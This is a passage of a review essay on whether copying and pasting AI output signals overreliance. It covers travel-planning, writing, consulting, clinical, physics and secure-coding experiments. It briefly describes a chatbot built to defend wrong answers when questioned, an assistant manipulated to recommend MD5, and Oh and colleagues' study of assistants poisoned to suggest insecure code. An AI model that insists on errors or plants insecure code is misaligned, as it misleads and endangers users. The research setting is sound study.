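Participants also copied in the summary task, where high scorers moved long passages at once. One reported giving the article to the chatbot, doing a "rough review" of the summary and finding it "basically consistent with the article". Some low scorers wrote most of the summary themselves and borrowed a few of the chatbot's sentences.

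In the ranking task, participants entered their answers by clicking, so a log of pastes would have missed anyone who copied the chatbot's whole ranking. The high scorers who switched to the chatbot for each item, three or four times in ten seconds, may have been copying it this way. That cluster had only seven people, compared with 17 in the cluster that read the answer and then worked through the items.

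In the last pattern, nine people with high scores stopped, apparently in doubt, and then questioned the chatbot, which does not suggest carelessness. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" The chatbot defended its ranking, as the researchers had instructed it to, and one participant wrote afterwards that "it convinced me". *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on AI errors, distinguishes between doubting an answer, trying to verify it and succeeding. These nine people got as far as trying to verify the answer, but they did so by asking the chatbot that had made the error.

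### Why pasting raises the score

In the summary and trip tasks, the score depends on how many errors a person meets as well as how many they miss. Suppose a traveller pastes text that contains *m* of the 20 planted errors and catches *c* of them. If no errors reach the plan in any other way,

score = (*m* − *c*) / 20 = (*m* / 20) × (1 − *c* / *m*)

The first factor is exposure, the share of the planted errors that the traveller pasted. The second is the share of the pasted errors that the traveller missed. Pasting more of the chatbot's text raises exposure even if the traveller checks equally well. The table shows three imaginary travellers.

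| Traveller | Errors in pasted text | Errors caught | Score | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Ben | 4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Carla | 12 | 6 | 0.30 | 50% |

Ana's score is twice Ben's, although neither caught any errors. Carla caught half of the errors she encountered, yet she looks more overreliant than Ben because she pasted three times as many as he did.

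Dividing the errors each person caught by the errors they met would avoid the problem. Ana and Ben would both get 0 and Carla would get 0.5. People who paste a lot might still score lower, but the difference would then reflect their checking rather than how the score is calculated.

Researchers cannot always tell which errors a person has encountered. Counting only errors in pasted text would leave out those that someone noticed while reading and chose not to paste. Counting every error on the screen would credit someone with catching a wrong museum price when they left it out only because they had no interest in museums. Ibrahim and colleagues also point out that a chatbot's output can be partly correct, so researchers have to score individual claims rather than whole answers. Liu and colleagues collected participants' conversations with the chatbot, which would at least let researchers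 count the errors each person saw.

A simpler solution is to show everyone the same errors. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this in effect by measuring the percentage of the AI system's wrong suggestions that a person accepted. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, also counts mistakes per opportunity. In 1.7% of the cases where teams started with the correct answer, they switched to the AI's wrong one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally makes the same separation between how often people follow an AI system and how well they can tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

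#### An experiment with equal exposure

Frequent copying can accompany good judgement when everyone sees the same number of errors. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues asked 34 employees of a large company to answer questions on topics such as leave, insurance and travel. Each person saw eight AI-written replies, four of them wrong, along with the company document containing the right information. The researchers judged whether each final answer used any of the AI's text.

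The employees used the AI's text in 92% of the tasks where it was right and 13% of those where it was wrong. They avoided most of the errors even though they used AI text in more than half of their answers (142 of 272). The percentages imply that about 18 of those 142 answers drew on a wrong reply.

They had advantages that the travellers in Liu and colleagues' experiment lacked. The documents were on the same screen and averaged about 555 words, and participants were told to verify the AI's reply. The measure is also generous, because it counts someone who ignored a wrong reply without noticing the mistake as having avoided it.

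Ashktorab and colleagues also logged each use of a copy button beside the AI's reply. Relying on the button alone would have missed 45 of the 142 answers that used AI text, almost a third, because the person had never pressed it. In ten other answers, the person had pressed the button but the final text showed no sign of the AI's reply.

#### The ranking score

Exposure is less of a problem in the ranking task, since the chatbot had one complete wrong ranking to give everyone. But the score has another flaw: it subtracts each person's error without help. The planted moon ranking is wrong by about six places per item. If two people copied it exactly, and their own desert rankings were wrong by two and five places per item, their values of *D* would be about 4 and 1. The person who knew more about survival would seem far more overreliant, although both had accepted the same errors.

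#### What survives the objection

The link between pasting and the score is real. Someone who follows Ana's plan will run into twice as many wrong prices and missing attractions as someone who follows Ben's, whatever the reason for the difference. The amount of pasted text is therefore useful for estimating how many errors a document contains.

The experiment cannot establish that people who paste more check less. The best evidence that they do is that low scorers sometimes changed pasted text and high scorers mostly did not. However, an edit may improve the style and leave a wrong price in place. The logs record typing and deletion after a paste, but the patterns do not connect those edits with the removal of particular errors.

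### Other reasons for caution

Because each window is assigned the score for the whole task, the analysis cannot show when an error entered the plan. Someone might paste and check three paragraphs in the first five minutes, then run short of time and paste a fourth without reading it. If the fourth paragraph contained eight errors, the windows in which the person checked the text would have the same high score as the one in which they didn't. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured overreliance only from the final result and could not follow how it changed during the task.

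Time pressure could have produced both the pasting and the errors. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested its effect in a game where people prescribed medicine to sick aliens. A simulated AI recommended a medicine, which was sometimes wrong or only second best. Among people who saw the recommendation along with the question, those without a timer took 76 seconds per question and accepted 41% of these poor recommendations, while those with a timer took 41 seconds and accepted 59%. Shaw and Nave saw a similar effect with a chatbot. With a 30-second limit, the share of wrong answers that people overruled fell by 12 percentage points, according to the Korean news site Digital Today.

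A participant who pasted quickly in Liu and colleagues' experiment may therefore have been trying to meet a deadline. The researchers had also set the task's difficulty so that participants would need the chatbot. The same person might paste less, or check more, if they had an afternoon to plan a real holiday.

The chatbot was also unusual because it made many errors by design and stuck to them when questioned. Liu and colleagues reasonably argue that real models sometimes do the same, but many correct themselves when a user objects. The nine people who questioned the survival ranking might have had much lower scores with a model that corrected itself. In everyday use, a pasted paragraph may also contain no errors, so a habit of pasting would do less damage than it did here.

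Automated scoring adds another uncertainty in the trip task. If GPT-4 detected planted errors more easily in their original wording than in a paraphrase, it would have counted a larger share of pasted errors than of reworded ones, making the link between pasting and errors look stronger than it was.

The researchers could not observe what participants were thinking. They interpret frequent pasting as fast, intuitive thinking and careful editing as slow, deliberate thinking, and they support this with accounts that participants wrote after each task. In pilot sessions, they asked people to think aloud, but people either stopped talking or found that it made the task harder. The written accounts are short and sometimes vague, and a participant who pasted without reading might not say so to a researcher who had warned about pay.

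The experiment did not include a programming task, and Liu and colleagues name code generation as a subject for future work. The results may not transfer to programming, because a programmer can paste a function to run it and then delete it. Liu and colleagues also say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance from behaviour. The patterns come from a modest number of people in one session, and nobody has shown that these patterns would identify high scorers in a new group.

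### Does copying predict errors in a later task?

Liu and colleagues measured copying and errors in the same task, so they could not test whether copying is a sign of a lasting habit of not checking. No published study appears to have tested this by measuring copying in one task and acceptance of errors in a later one.

The nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Swaroop and colleagues had people play the alien game for 20 minutes. They calculated the share of poor recommendations that each person accepted in the first ten minutes and in the last ten, and divided the players into a higher and a lower half each time. A person's group in the first ten minutes helped predict their group in the last ten, both with a timer (136 people) and without one (130 people). Judging by the strength of the statistical results, about two in three people stayed in the same group, compared with the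 half expected by chance.

This is better evidence of a personal tendency than a count of errors in a finished plan, because it measures the share of poor recommendations accepted. Personality questionnaires did not predict who would accept more to a statistically significant degree, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which a general inclination to trust did not predict reliance either. Observing people's behavior may therefore reveal more about this tendency than personality questionnaires do.

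The tendency may not be very durable, though. In another experiment, Swaroop and colleagues divided the game into four five-minute shifts and switched the timer on and off between them. Behaviour in the first shift predicted behaviour in the other three when the first shift had a timer but not when it had none, although the comparison without a timer included only 41 people. Both experiments used the same kind of question throughout and finished within the hour. Players chose a medicine by clicking, so the experiments did not test whether people who copy text are the ones who go on accepting errors.

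Several other studies look at what people do after encountering AI errors, but they don't test whether people would catch a new one. Scientific American reported an experiment in which people labelled images with help from a fictional AI system that leaned towards one kind of mistake. They went on making that kind of mistake after the suggestions stopped. Vicente and colleagues (2025) used a similar two-phase design with 86 medical students. One group classified tissue samples first with partly faulty AI advice and then alone, while a control group worked alone throughout. In both experiments, the unaided phase measures the AI system's lasting effect on people's own errors, but it includes no new AI error for them to accept or reject. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* (2026) sets out a programming experiment in which participants receive bad advice in one task and good advice in the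 next. The later task can show whether they have become too suspicious, but not whether they would miss another mistake.

Copying would probably predict only part of what people do later. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI systems said they checked more when the stakes were high and less when they were short of time or had seen the system succeed repeatedly. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." If these accounts are typical, a person's copying depends on the task and on their history with the system. Someone who pastes meeting notes unread may check a contract line by line. But a person who has stopped checking because a system has been reliable is less likely to notice when it fails.

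A direct test would need two parts. In the first, people would work with accurate output while software recorded how much they copied and what they did with it. The output should be accurate because noticing an early error could change how people behave later. In the second, everyone would review output with the same planted errors, and researchers would compare the share each person caught. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) shows that the second part is practical. Its 214 participants all reviewed the same five AI-written plans and drafts, and three of the plans contained planted errors.

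### Checks that repeated pasting would trigger

Liu and colleagues suggest that software could detect their five patterns and offer help when one appears. If a user repeatedly pasted text from a chatbot, the system would highlight the names and numbers in that text to encourage the user to verify them. It could also search outside sources for supporting evidence and show a confidence score for each highlighted item, with links to the evidence.

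If a user scrolled quickly and pasted large blocks, the system would divide the text into pieces, possibly as short as a sentence, and ask the user to check each one quickly before it was inserted. The system might also limit scrolling speed. If a user kept sending similar questions to the chatbot, the system could suggest a search engine or have the chatbot ask questions instead of giving answers.

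The researchers did not test any of these ideas, though others have run experiments on ways to make people think before they accept AI output. The highlighting makes sense in the terms Vasconcelos and colleagues use, because it would reduce the effort of checking. The case for it also holds whether or not people who paste a lot are careless, because a pasted admission price is worth verifying whoever pasted it, and someone who pastes many prices has more to verify.

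However, frequency may be the wrong trigger. A traveller who pastes an entire itinerary at once could bring in all 20 errors with a single paste, while many of the low scorers pasted more than once a minute. The length of the pasted text would be a better guide to how much there is to check. The system would also need to ignore text that users paste into the chatbot, which it could do by recording the page where each paste occurs. It would still miss people who retype an answer or put it in their own words, as many of the employees in Ashktorab and colleagues' study did.

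The number of users who would see an unnecessary warning depends on how common unchecked pasting is, which this experiment was not designed to estimate. Liu and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold to the user and the task, because the same behaviour can carry different risks. A slow, sentence-by-sentence review might be reasonable for medical advice but annoying for a list of cafés, and people annoyed by a warning may learn to click past it.

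## Writing and information experiments

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the chatbot was designed to give wrong answers, so pasting them was bound to lead to errors. Outside such experiments, a chatbot's draft may be better than what the user would have written, and using it unchanged can be the right decision. Experiments on writing and information tasks cover both situations.

### When the draft is good

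For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each wrote two pieces, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email, meant to take 20 to 30 minutes each. Between the two tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second piece. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups spent similar time on registration. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

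Of those offered ChatGPT, 80% used it. The group took 40% less time than the control group, and its grades were 18% higher.

The website saved each person's text every minute, so Noy and Zhang could see what happened after a large block of text appeared. Of the participants, 33% said they had submitted ChatGPT's first output without editing it, and 53% said they had edited it. Those who edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting, and most of them for two minutes or less. They typically filled in a placeholder or moved a sentence. Nearly everyone who used ChatGPT therefore delegated almost the whole task to it, which the researchers allowed.

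The exact share of unedited work is uncertain. In their working paper of March 2023, Noy and Zhang put it at 68%, about twice the later figure. The later shares also add up to 86%, more than the 80% who used ChatGPT, so they may be percentages of users rather than of the whole group. In both versions, people did little after pasting, and what they did made no difference to their grades.

Two findings suggest that editing did not help. Participants who stayed active longer after pasting did not get higher grades, but this is weak evidence by itself because someone with a poor draft might work on it longer, and the graders agreed with each other only moderately. Noy and Zhang also had graders mark raw ChatGPT output, and participants who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than the raw text.

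In the control group, people who did well on the first task tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.41. Among those offered ChatGPT, the correlation was 0.14, as one would expect if many of the second pieces were written mostly by ChatGPT.

A rough calculation suggests that the participants were reasonable. Many of them earned $1 for each grade point, and pay averaged $17 an hour. At that rate, 3.3 minutes of editing took about 93 cents' worth of time, so it was worthwhile only if it raised the grade by almost a full point. Other participants could earn an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7, and they saved just as much time. Some people also preferred ChatGPT's text when speed no longer mattered. After the second task, Noy and Zhang showed some of the ChatGPT group their own first piece again, and 19% of them replaced it with ChatGPT's version.

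We can learn little about errors from these results. The researchers avoided tasks that required precise facts, partly because checking every claim would have cost too much. Participants might have faced no penalty for an invented statistic in a press release. We also cannot tell from the minute-by-minute copies who read the draft before submitting it.

### Consultants with a right and a wrong kind of task

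*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) studied management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what a model can do. A model may do one task well and get another wrong, even though the two seem equally hard to a person.

The experiment had 758 participants. About half developed ideas for new products, which GPT-4 did well. The rest worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it lay beyond GPT-4's abilities. Within each half, some consultants worked alone, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 plus a short overview of how to write prompts. The journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* gives these averages:

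| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products: quality grade | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Business problem: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem: coherence grade | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Business problem: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the business problem, consultants with GPT-4 were wrong more often than those without it, but their work was more coherent. A manager who judged the memos by how well they read would have preferred the less accurate group. There was no sign that the prompt overview improved accuracy. Of the consultants who received it, 60% were correct, compared with 71% of those who used GPT-4 without it, though with about 120 people in each group this difference could be chance.

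On the product task, BCG found that people gained most when they did not try to improve GPT-4's output, which fits the advice that Noy and Zhang's results would suggest. Around 90% of participants did better with GPT-4. A consultant who had learned from that task to leave the output alone would have been badly prepared for the business problem, and could not have told from GPT-4's prose that this approach no longer worked.

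#### Handing over the whole problem

A later analysis looked at how the consultants had worked. Walsh's *3 ways to use AI* describes 244 BCG employees who had to recommend which of a company's three brands deserved investment. They had interview notes, business data and a GPT-4 tool that recorded their conversations. These are apparently the same people who had GPT-4 for the business problem in the original experiment, since that group also numbered 244.

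The researchers sorted them into three groups by how they used GPT-4. "Self-automators", 27% of the total, handed it nearly the whole task. "Cyborgs", 60%, went back and forth with it at every stage, sometimes taking its advice and sometimes disputing it. "Centaurs", 14%, did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 narrow questions, such as the formula for a compound growth rate.

Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Self-automators wrote the least persuasive memos, even though they relied on GPT-4 the most.

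This is some evidence that wholesale delegation is associated with accepting errors. But the cyborgs questioned GPT-4 and were still less accurate than the centaurs. A log of pastes might have classed many of the cyborgs as critical users, since they were plainly engaged with the work. Like the participants who argued with Liu and colleagues' chatbot, they tested the model's answer largely by talking to the model, whereas the centaurs had their own answer to compare it with.

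In Fortune (2026), the researchers attribute the centaurs' accuracy to keeping control of the analysis. That may be right, but nobody assigned the consultants to a style of working with AI. Those who already knew how to solve the problem had less reason to hand it to the AI and would probably have done well anyway.

Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, thinks the share in ordinary offices is higher than 27%, because these consultants were motivated and knew that researchers were studying them. She told Walsh that in many organisations people copy information into an AI system, change it slightly and paste the results into their work. This is an informed guess, since the experiment did not observe those offices.

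### Physicians who send a faulty reply

Some health systems now use AI to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through online portals. The doctor can send the draft, edit it or discard it. Sending it unedited amounts to copying and pasting AI output.

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, according to the PcMED Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, some of which had serious safety implications, Medical Economics reports.

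On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician addressed all four. Of the physicians, 90% called the drafts trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate.

Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts with no edits at all, according to another summary by epocrates. The difference between this figure and the two thirds is informative. Out of every 100 faulty drafts:

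- physicians sent about 35 to 45 unchanged, with the error in them
- they edited about 22 to 32 but left the error in
- they corrected about 33

So a third or more of the accepted errors may have been in drafts that a physician had edited. A hospital that looked only for unedited replies would miss these errors. The physicians had probably read the drafts, since they changed them, but still overlooked the mistakes or did not recognise them as mistakes.

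The summaries don't give the share of correct drafts that physicians sent unedited, so it is unclear whether the physicians could tell good drafts from bad. If they also sent 40% of the correct drafts unedited, their editing was unrelated to accuracy, whereas a share of 80% would mean they were responding to something in the faulty drafts, though not reliably enough.

#### Simulation and clinic

Experience in clinics has been different. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In pilots with real patients, clinicians seldom used the drafts, and nearly all the drafts needed editing before sending. A busy physician in a clinic can ignore the draft and type two sentences instead, while dealing with the draft is the assigned task in a simulation. Low use limits the number of errors that reach patients, but it is not a measure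 of how carefully physicians read the drafts they do use.

Errors are also less common in some other sets of drafts than in the simulation, where four of the 18 drafts were faulty. When Mass General Brigham, a hospital system, tested GPT-4's replies, 58% were acceptable without editing and 7% would have been unsafe if sent unedited. If physicians used every draft and missed two thirds of the unsafe ones, about one in 21 replies sent to patients would be unsafe. This estimate is crude because the two studies defined errors differently, and people may be worse at noticing errors they rarely see.

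Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may need longer to edit a draft than to write their own. If so, a physician saves time only on drafts that need little or no editing. Someone who uses the tool to save time therefore has a reason to judge a draft acceptable even when it isn't.

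### Students and physics problems

The professionals in these experiments had the training to spot a mistake, but Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2024), in *Unreflected Acceptance*, studied people who were still learning. They gave university students 30 minutes to solve four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. One group of 27 could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), and another of 12 could use a search engine. The researchers had made sure that neither tool would directly produce a complete solution, though both could give useful hints.

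The problems were too hard for both groups. Out of 12 possible points, the ChatGPT users scored 1.04 on average and the search users 1.83, a statistically significant difference. The tools may not explain all of the difference, since Krupp and colleagues recruited the groups separately. Most of the search group worked online, while all of the ChatGPT users came in person.

#### Pasting the question in

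In a study by Krupp and colleagues, ChatGPT users pasted the text of a problem unchanged in 42% of their queries, compared with 4% for search engine users. The paper's counts give a slightly larger gap, with pasting making up 84 of 173 coded uses of ChatGPT (49%) and 3 of 92 uses of the search engine (3%). The researchers regard the pasting as a sign of limited reflection.

A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that a chatbot can work with a whole paragraph, whereas a search engine needs a few good keywords. Some students did paste because they didn't know how to begin, but another said in an interview that the aim was to see how ChatGPT would handle the problem. A student who was short of time handed over more of the work.

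None of these pastes put a wrong answer into the student's solution. The source of the final answers is a better measure of copied output. In 62% of cases, the student's final result had appeared in the conversation with ChatGPT, and Krupp and colleagues counted it as taken from there. Students reached another 28% of results on their own. The 62% could include a few results that students worked out themselves but that also appeared in ChatGPT's output.

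#### Believing the answer

Students could rate each ChatGPT answer as good, neutral or bad. They rated 165 answers, 47% of them as good, while two physicists judged only about 22% of ChatGPT's answers to be correct. According to the paper's abstract, students mistakenly believed nearly half of the solutions to be correct. That overstates the result, because some of the answers students rated as good were correct.

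The paper's other figures make it possible to reconstruct what happened. Students gave a good rating to 91% of the correct answers. If 22% of the rated answers were correct, every 100 of them would divide roughly like this:

| | Student rated it good | Student rated it neutral or bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Wrong answer | 27 | 51 | 78 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

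Of the 47 answers that students rated as good, 27 (57%) were wrong. Krupp and colleagues call this the "false-positive rate" and describe it as more than half of all the answers, which is impossible because students rated fewer than half of all the answers as good. The false-positive rate usually means the share of wrong answers that were rated as good, which here is 27 of 78, or about 35%.

These students rejected or doubted about two thirds of the wrong answers, but most of the answers they believed were still wrong because ChatGPT was wrong so often. A good rating is also a belief about the answer, so it is closer to trust than to reliance.

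Krupp and colleagues do not report whether the students who pasted the most also believed the most wrong answers. The 42% and the 57% are both group averages, and neither figure would have to change if pasting and believing wrong answers were unrelated. The logs contain each prompt with its answer and rating, so a comparison would be possible, but it would have to account for any difference in answer quality between pasted prompts and others.

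Afterwards, the ChatGPT users rated their tool's accuracy at 58.0 on average on a scale from 0 to 100, and the search users rated theirs at 59.6. The students who did worse with ChatGPT did not rate it unusually highly.

#### Newer physics studies

Students who paste a problem into a current model are much more likely to get a correct solution than they were in 2023. *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) found that models had surpassed human performance on Olympiad problems, but warns that students with a weak grounding in physics may struggle to find the subtle errors that remain. A student who accepted every answer in 2023 would have been wrong most of the time and might soon have noticed. Because most answers are now correct, students have fewer occasions to unlearn the habit.

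Students' expectations of language models have risen as the models have improved. *Skepticism vs. Convenience* (2026) surveyed 52 physics students before they had any lessons about AI. Of these students, 79% agreed that language models solve introductory problems very accurately, and 54% thought that a model could accurately check their own work for mistakes. The survey recorded opinions rather than behavior, but a student who holds both views may see little point in checking an answer without a model's help.

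In *Help or Hype?*, Mirza and Rebello (2025) observed 49 students using ChatGPT during a graded quiz. The students solved a problem about a firecracker thrown from a platform in a steady wind, first without AI and then in a harder version with ChatGPT available. The rules for the second problem forbade students to paste in the question and have ChatGPT solve it.

The 39 students who used ChatGPT gained 0.43 points on average from the first problem to the second, while the 10 who chose not to use it lost 1.8 points. The difference falls just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.06). The students also decided for themselves whether to use ChatGPT, and half of those who declined had scored at least 87% on the first problem, which left them more room to fall than to rise.

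Students whose scores fell had often left part of the problem, such as the acceleration, out of their prompts. ChatGPT then tended to make mistakes, for instance about which way the wind pushed. Students who described the situation fully got better answers. Pasting in the whole question would have avoided the omissions, so a rule against doing so may prevent some thoughtless use but also cause errors from incomplete prompts.

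A few students did catch and correct ChatGPT's errors. They were among the smaller number who had used it to check work they had already done. Like the centaurs at BCG, they had their own solution to compare with the model's. Mirza and Rebello did not measure how much of ChatGPT's output students copied into their answers, so their study does not show whether the students who copied less were the ones who caught the errors.

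### Influence without copying

People who write their own text after reading a suggestion may still take much from it. Welzel and Vincent studied this influence with 47 participants, who read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years" and completed two writing tasks about it, one with an AI suggestion on the screen and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and an outline of key points for the creative task.

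The researchers compared each response with the suggestion in four ways:

- **Words:** the Jaccard similarity of the two texts.
- **Structure:** how closely the texts match when a program labels every word with its part of speech.
- **Meaning:** how close the texts are after a neural network has turned each into a list of numbers that represents its content.
- **Sentiment:** how far the positive, negative and neutral sentences in one text match those in the other.

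They also scored the responses of people who had not seen the suggestion, to provide a baseline.

| | Analytical task, no AI | Analytical task, with AI | Creative task, no AI | Creative task, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.104 | 0.128 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Structure | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Meaning | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
| Sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147 | 0.011 | 0.036 |

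All eight scores rose slightly. The increases in words, structure and sentiment were statistically significant in the analytical task, but only the increase in sentiment was significant in the creative task. Welzel and Vincent ran many such tests and treat the results as exploratory, which is sensible because a few would not be significant by a stricter standard. A pasted suggestion would have scored close to 1 for words, so participants were not copying whole answers.

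Welzel and Vincent told participants not to use outside AI systems and excluded seven of the original 54 (13%) for using external tools, apparently to paste in their output. That was sensible for a study of one particular suggestion, but it means that the remaining 47 cannot be used to estimate how common wholesale pasting is.

Participants' accounts suggest that they borrowed ideas more often than phrases. Of the 47, 37 said they had used the suggestion. Of these, 22 (59.5%) said it gave them direction, and 10 (27%) mentioned wording or paraphrase. More people reported using the outline in the creative task (22) than the full answer in the analytical task (15), although word overlap rose clearly only in the analytical task. An outline can guide a whole piece of writing while barely affecting its vocabulary. In 28 of the 47 reflections, the writer expected the response would have been different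 without the suggestion.

The suggestion did not save these writers any time. They took about 18 minutes on the analytical task with it and 15 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Noy and Zhang's participants finished so quickly because they did not write the text themselves.

The research team had checked the suggestions for accuracy and found no errors, so the experiment measures influence but cannot measure whether writers accept errors. Welzel and Vincent make the same distinction and call what they measured "adoption". If the suggestion had misread the story's twist ending, a writer who took only its direction might have built an entire response on the misreading, with very little overlap in wording. By contrast, a comparison of texts would easily find the suggestions that writers in CoAuthor accepted, since they changed so little of them.

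#### A display of overlap

Welzel and Vincent then built a text editor that shows writers how much they are borrowing from AI output. The writer saves any output they have consulted, and bars at the side of the screen show how similar the draft is to it. The bars update as the writer types. Four university students tried the editor while writing three paragraphs on a topic of their choice, using any AI system they liked and describing their thoughts aloud.

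The four students reacted to the bars in different ways. One saw a bar jump just after pasting and found that helpful. Another kept trying to push the bars down. A third had expected the draft's structure to be closer to the AI's and felt reassured. The fourth looked at the panel and concluded, "I could rely more on it".

The trial had four students, too few to show whether such a display changes how people write, and it did not test whether the display helps them find mistakes. The bars, like any measure of overlap, would fall if a student reworded a false sentence without correcting it.

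## Programming experiments

Unlike writers, programmers can easily check what they paste by running it. Some mistakes show up immediately because the program stops or prints the wrong number. But running the code tests only the cases that the programmer thinks to try. Code that has a security flaw or omits a requirement may work until someone exploits the flaw or needs the missing part.

### A function that passes its test

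Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, asked programmers to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". One participant asked an AI assistant for the function and accepted a version that checked only whether the file's path began with the folder's name. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```python
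def open_safe(path):
    if not path.startswith("/safedir"):
        return None
    return open(path)
```

A programmer might try the first two paths below and conclude that the function works.

| Path | Should it open? | Does it open? |
|---|---|---|
| `/safedir/notes.txt` | Yes | Yes |
| `/home/ana/diary.txt` | No | No |
| `/safedir/../home/ana/diary.txt` | No | Yes |

Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so the third path leads out of the safe folder even though it starts there. A secure function would work out where the path ends up before comparing that location with "/safedir".

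Another participant had to write code that signs a message, so that the recipient can verify who sent it. The assistant's code would not run because a line was missing. The participant used the error messages to find and fix the problem, wrote some tests, and submitted the code once it passed them, but it was still insecure. Editing and testing the code is more than many people do, but these tests checked only whether the code produced a signature.

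### Whether changing the code made it safer

Perry and colleagues randomly assigned 33 people to work with an assistant built on Codex, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, and 14 to work without AI. Most participants were students. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours for the programming tasks. The table gives the results for four of the tasks.

| Task | Secure, no AI | Secure, with AI | Working but insecure, no AI | Working but insecure, with AI |
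|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 43% | 21% | 7% | 36% |
| Sign a message | 21% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files in one folder only | 29% | 12% | 7% | 30% |
| Add a row to a database | 50% | 36% | 21% | 27% |

The remaining answers were only partly secure, did not work or were impossible to judge. Most of the working code for signing messages was classed as "partly secure" because it used a poor source of random numbers. A fifth task, formatting a number in C, showed no large difference in security.

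People with the assistant wrote secure code less often on all four tasks in the table, yet on average they rated their answers as more secure. The groups were small, however, and one person makes up 7% of the group without AI. When Perry and colleagues combined the tasks and adjusted for security classes, student status and programming experience, the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

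The study's software logged a copy each time someone moved an AI answer into the main editor. On the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's answers, compared with 7% for people with experience. Security knowledge may therefore explain part of any link between copying and insecure code, since someone who recognises a dangerous answer has a reason not to copy it.

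The researchers measured how much people changed the assistant's code by comparing each final answer with the most similar output the assistant had given that person. They found that 87% of the secure answers differed substantially from that output, while insecure and partly secure answers ranged from near copies to very different code. This is some evidence, though weaker than it first appears, that people who changed the code wrote safer programs.

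Of the secure answers, 87% differed from the assistant's code, but the chance that a changed answer was secure could still be low, because some insecure answers also differed a great deal. The measure also counts programmers who ignored the assistant as having edited its code heavily. The published percentages imply that the AI group gave about 31 secure answers, about seven of them in the C task, where nobody copied any AI output.

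The result also depends on the model. Only about four of the 31 secure answers closely resembled Codex's output, which suggests that Codex seldom wrote secure code for these tasks. Programmers who kept its answer usually kept a flaw, much as people who pasted more of the faulty travel advice in Liu and colleagues' study pasted more errors. With a model that uses safe methods by default, a programmer who edits the code could just as easily remove a protection as fix a flaw.

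The comparison between people with and without the assistant was randomised, but the one between those who kept its code and those who changed it was not, because participants chose whether to edit.

### A planted flaw and a warning

Password storage is a good test of unchecked copying because a login page can work normally while storing passwords unsafely. A secure site stores only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. MD5, an old hashing method, is so fast that an attacker who steals the database can test an enormous number of guesses.

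In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password storage task. Three of the four groups had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5. The researchers also tested whether prompts about security, warnings that the AI's suggestion was insecure, and published guidelines on storing passwords would make developers more careful.

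These measures made people more aware of security, but 32% of those who learned that the AI's recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak suggestion. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and many were confident about it.

The 32% measures error acceptance rather than copying, and it does not show that these developers skipped the check. Some may have considered the warning, looked at the code and reached the wrong conclusion. A second reminder to check would help them less than a plain statement that MD5 is unsafe for passwords, along with a working replacement.

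The type of assistant may matter too. Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, studied assistants that an attacker had corrupted to suggest insecure code. Developers whose tool generated code on request included insecure code more often than those with a completion tool or no tool, possibly because a person who receives a whole function has less need to work out each line.

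### When the pasted code is safer

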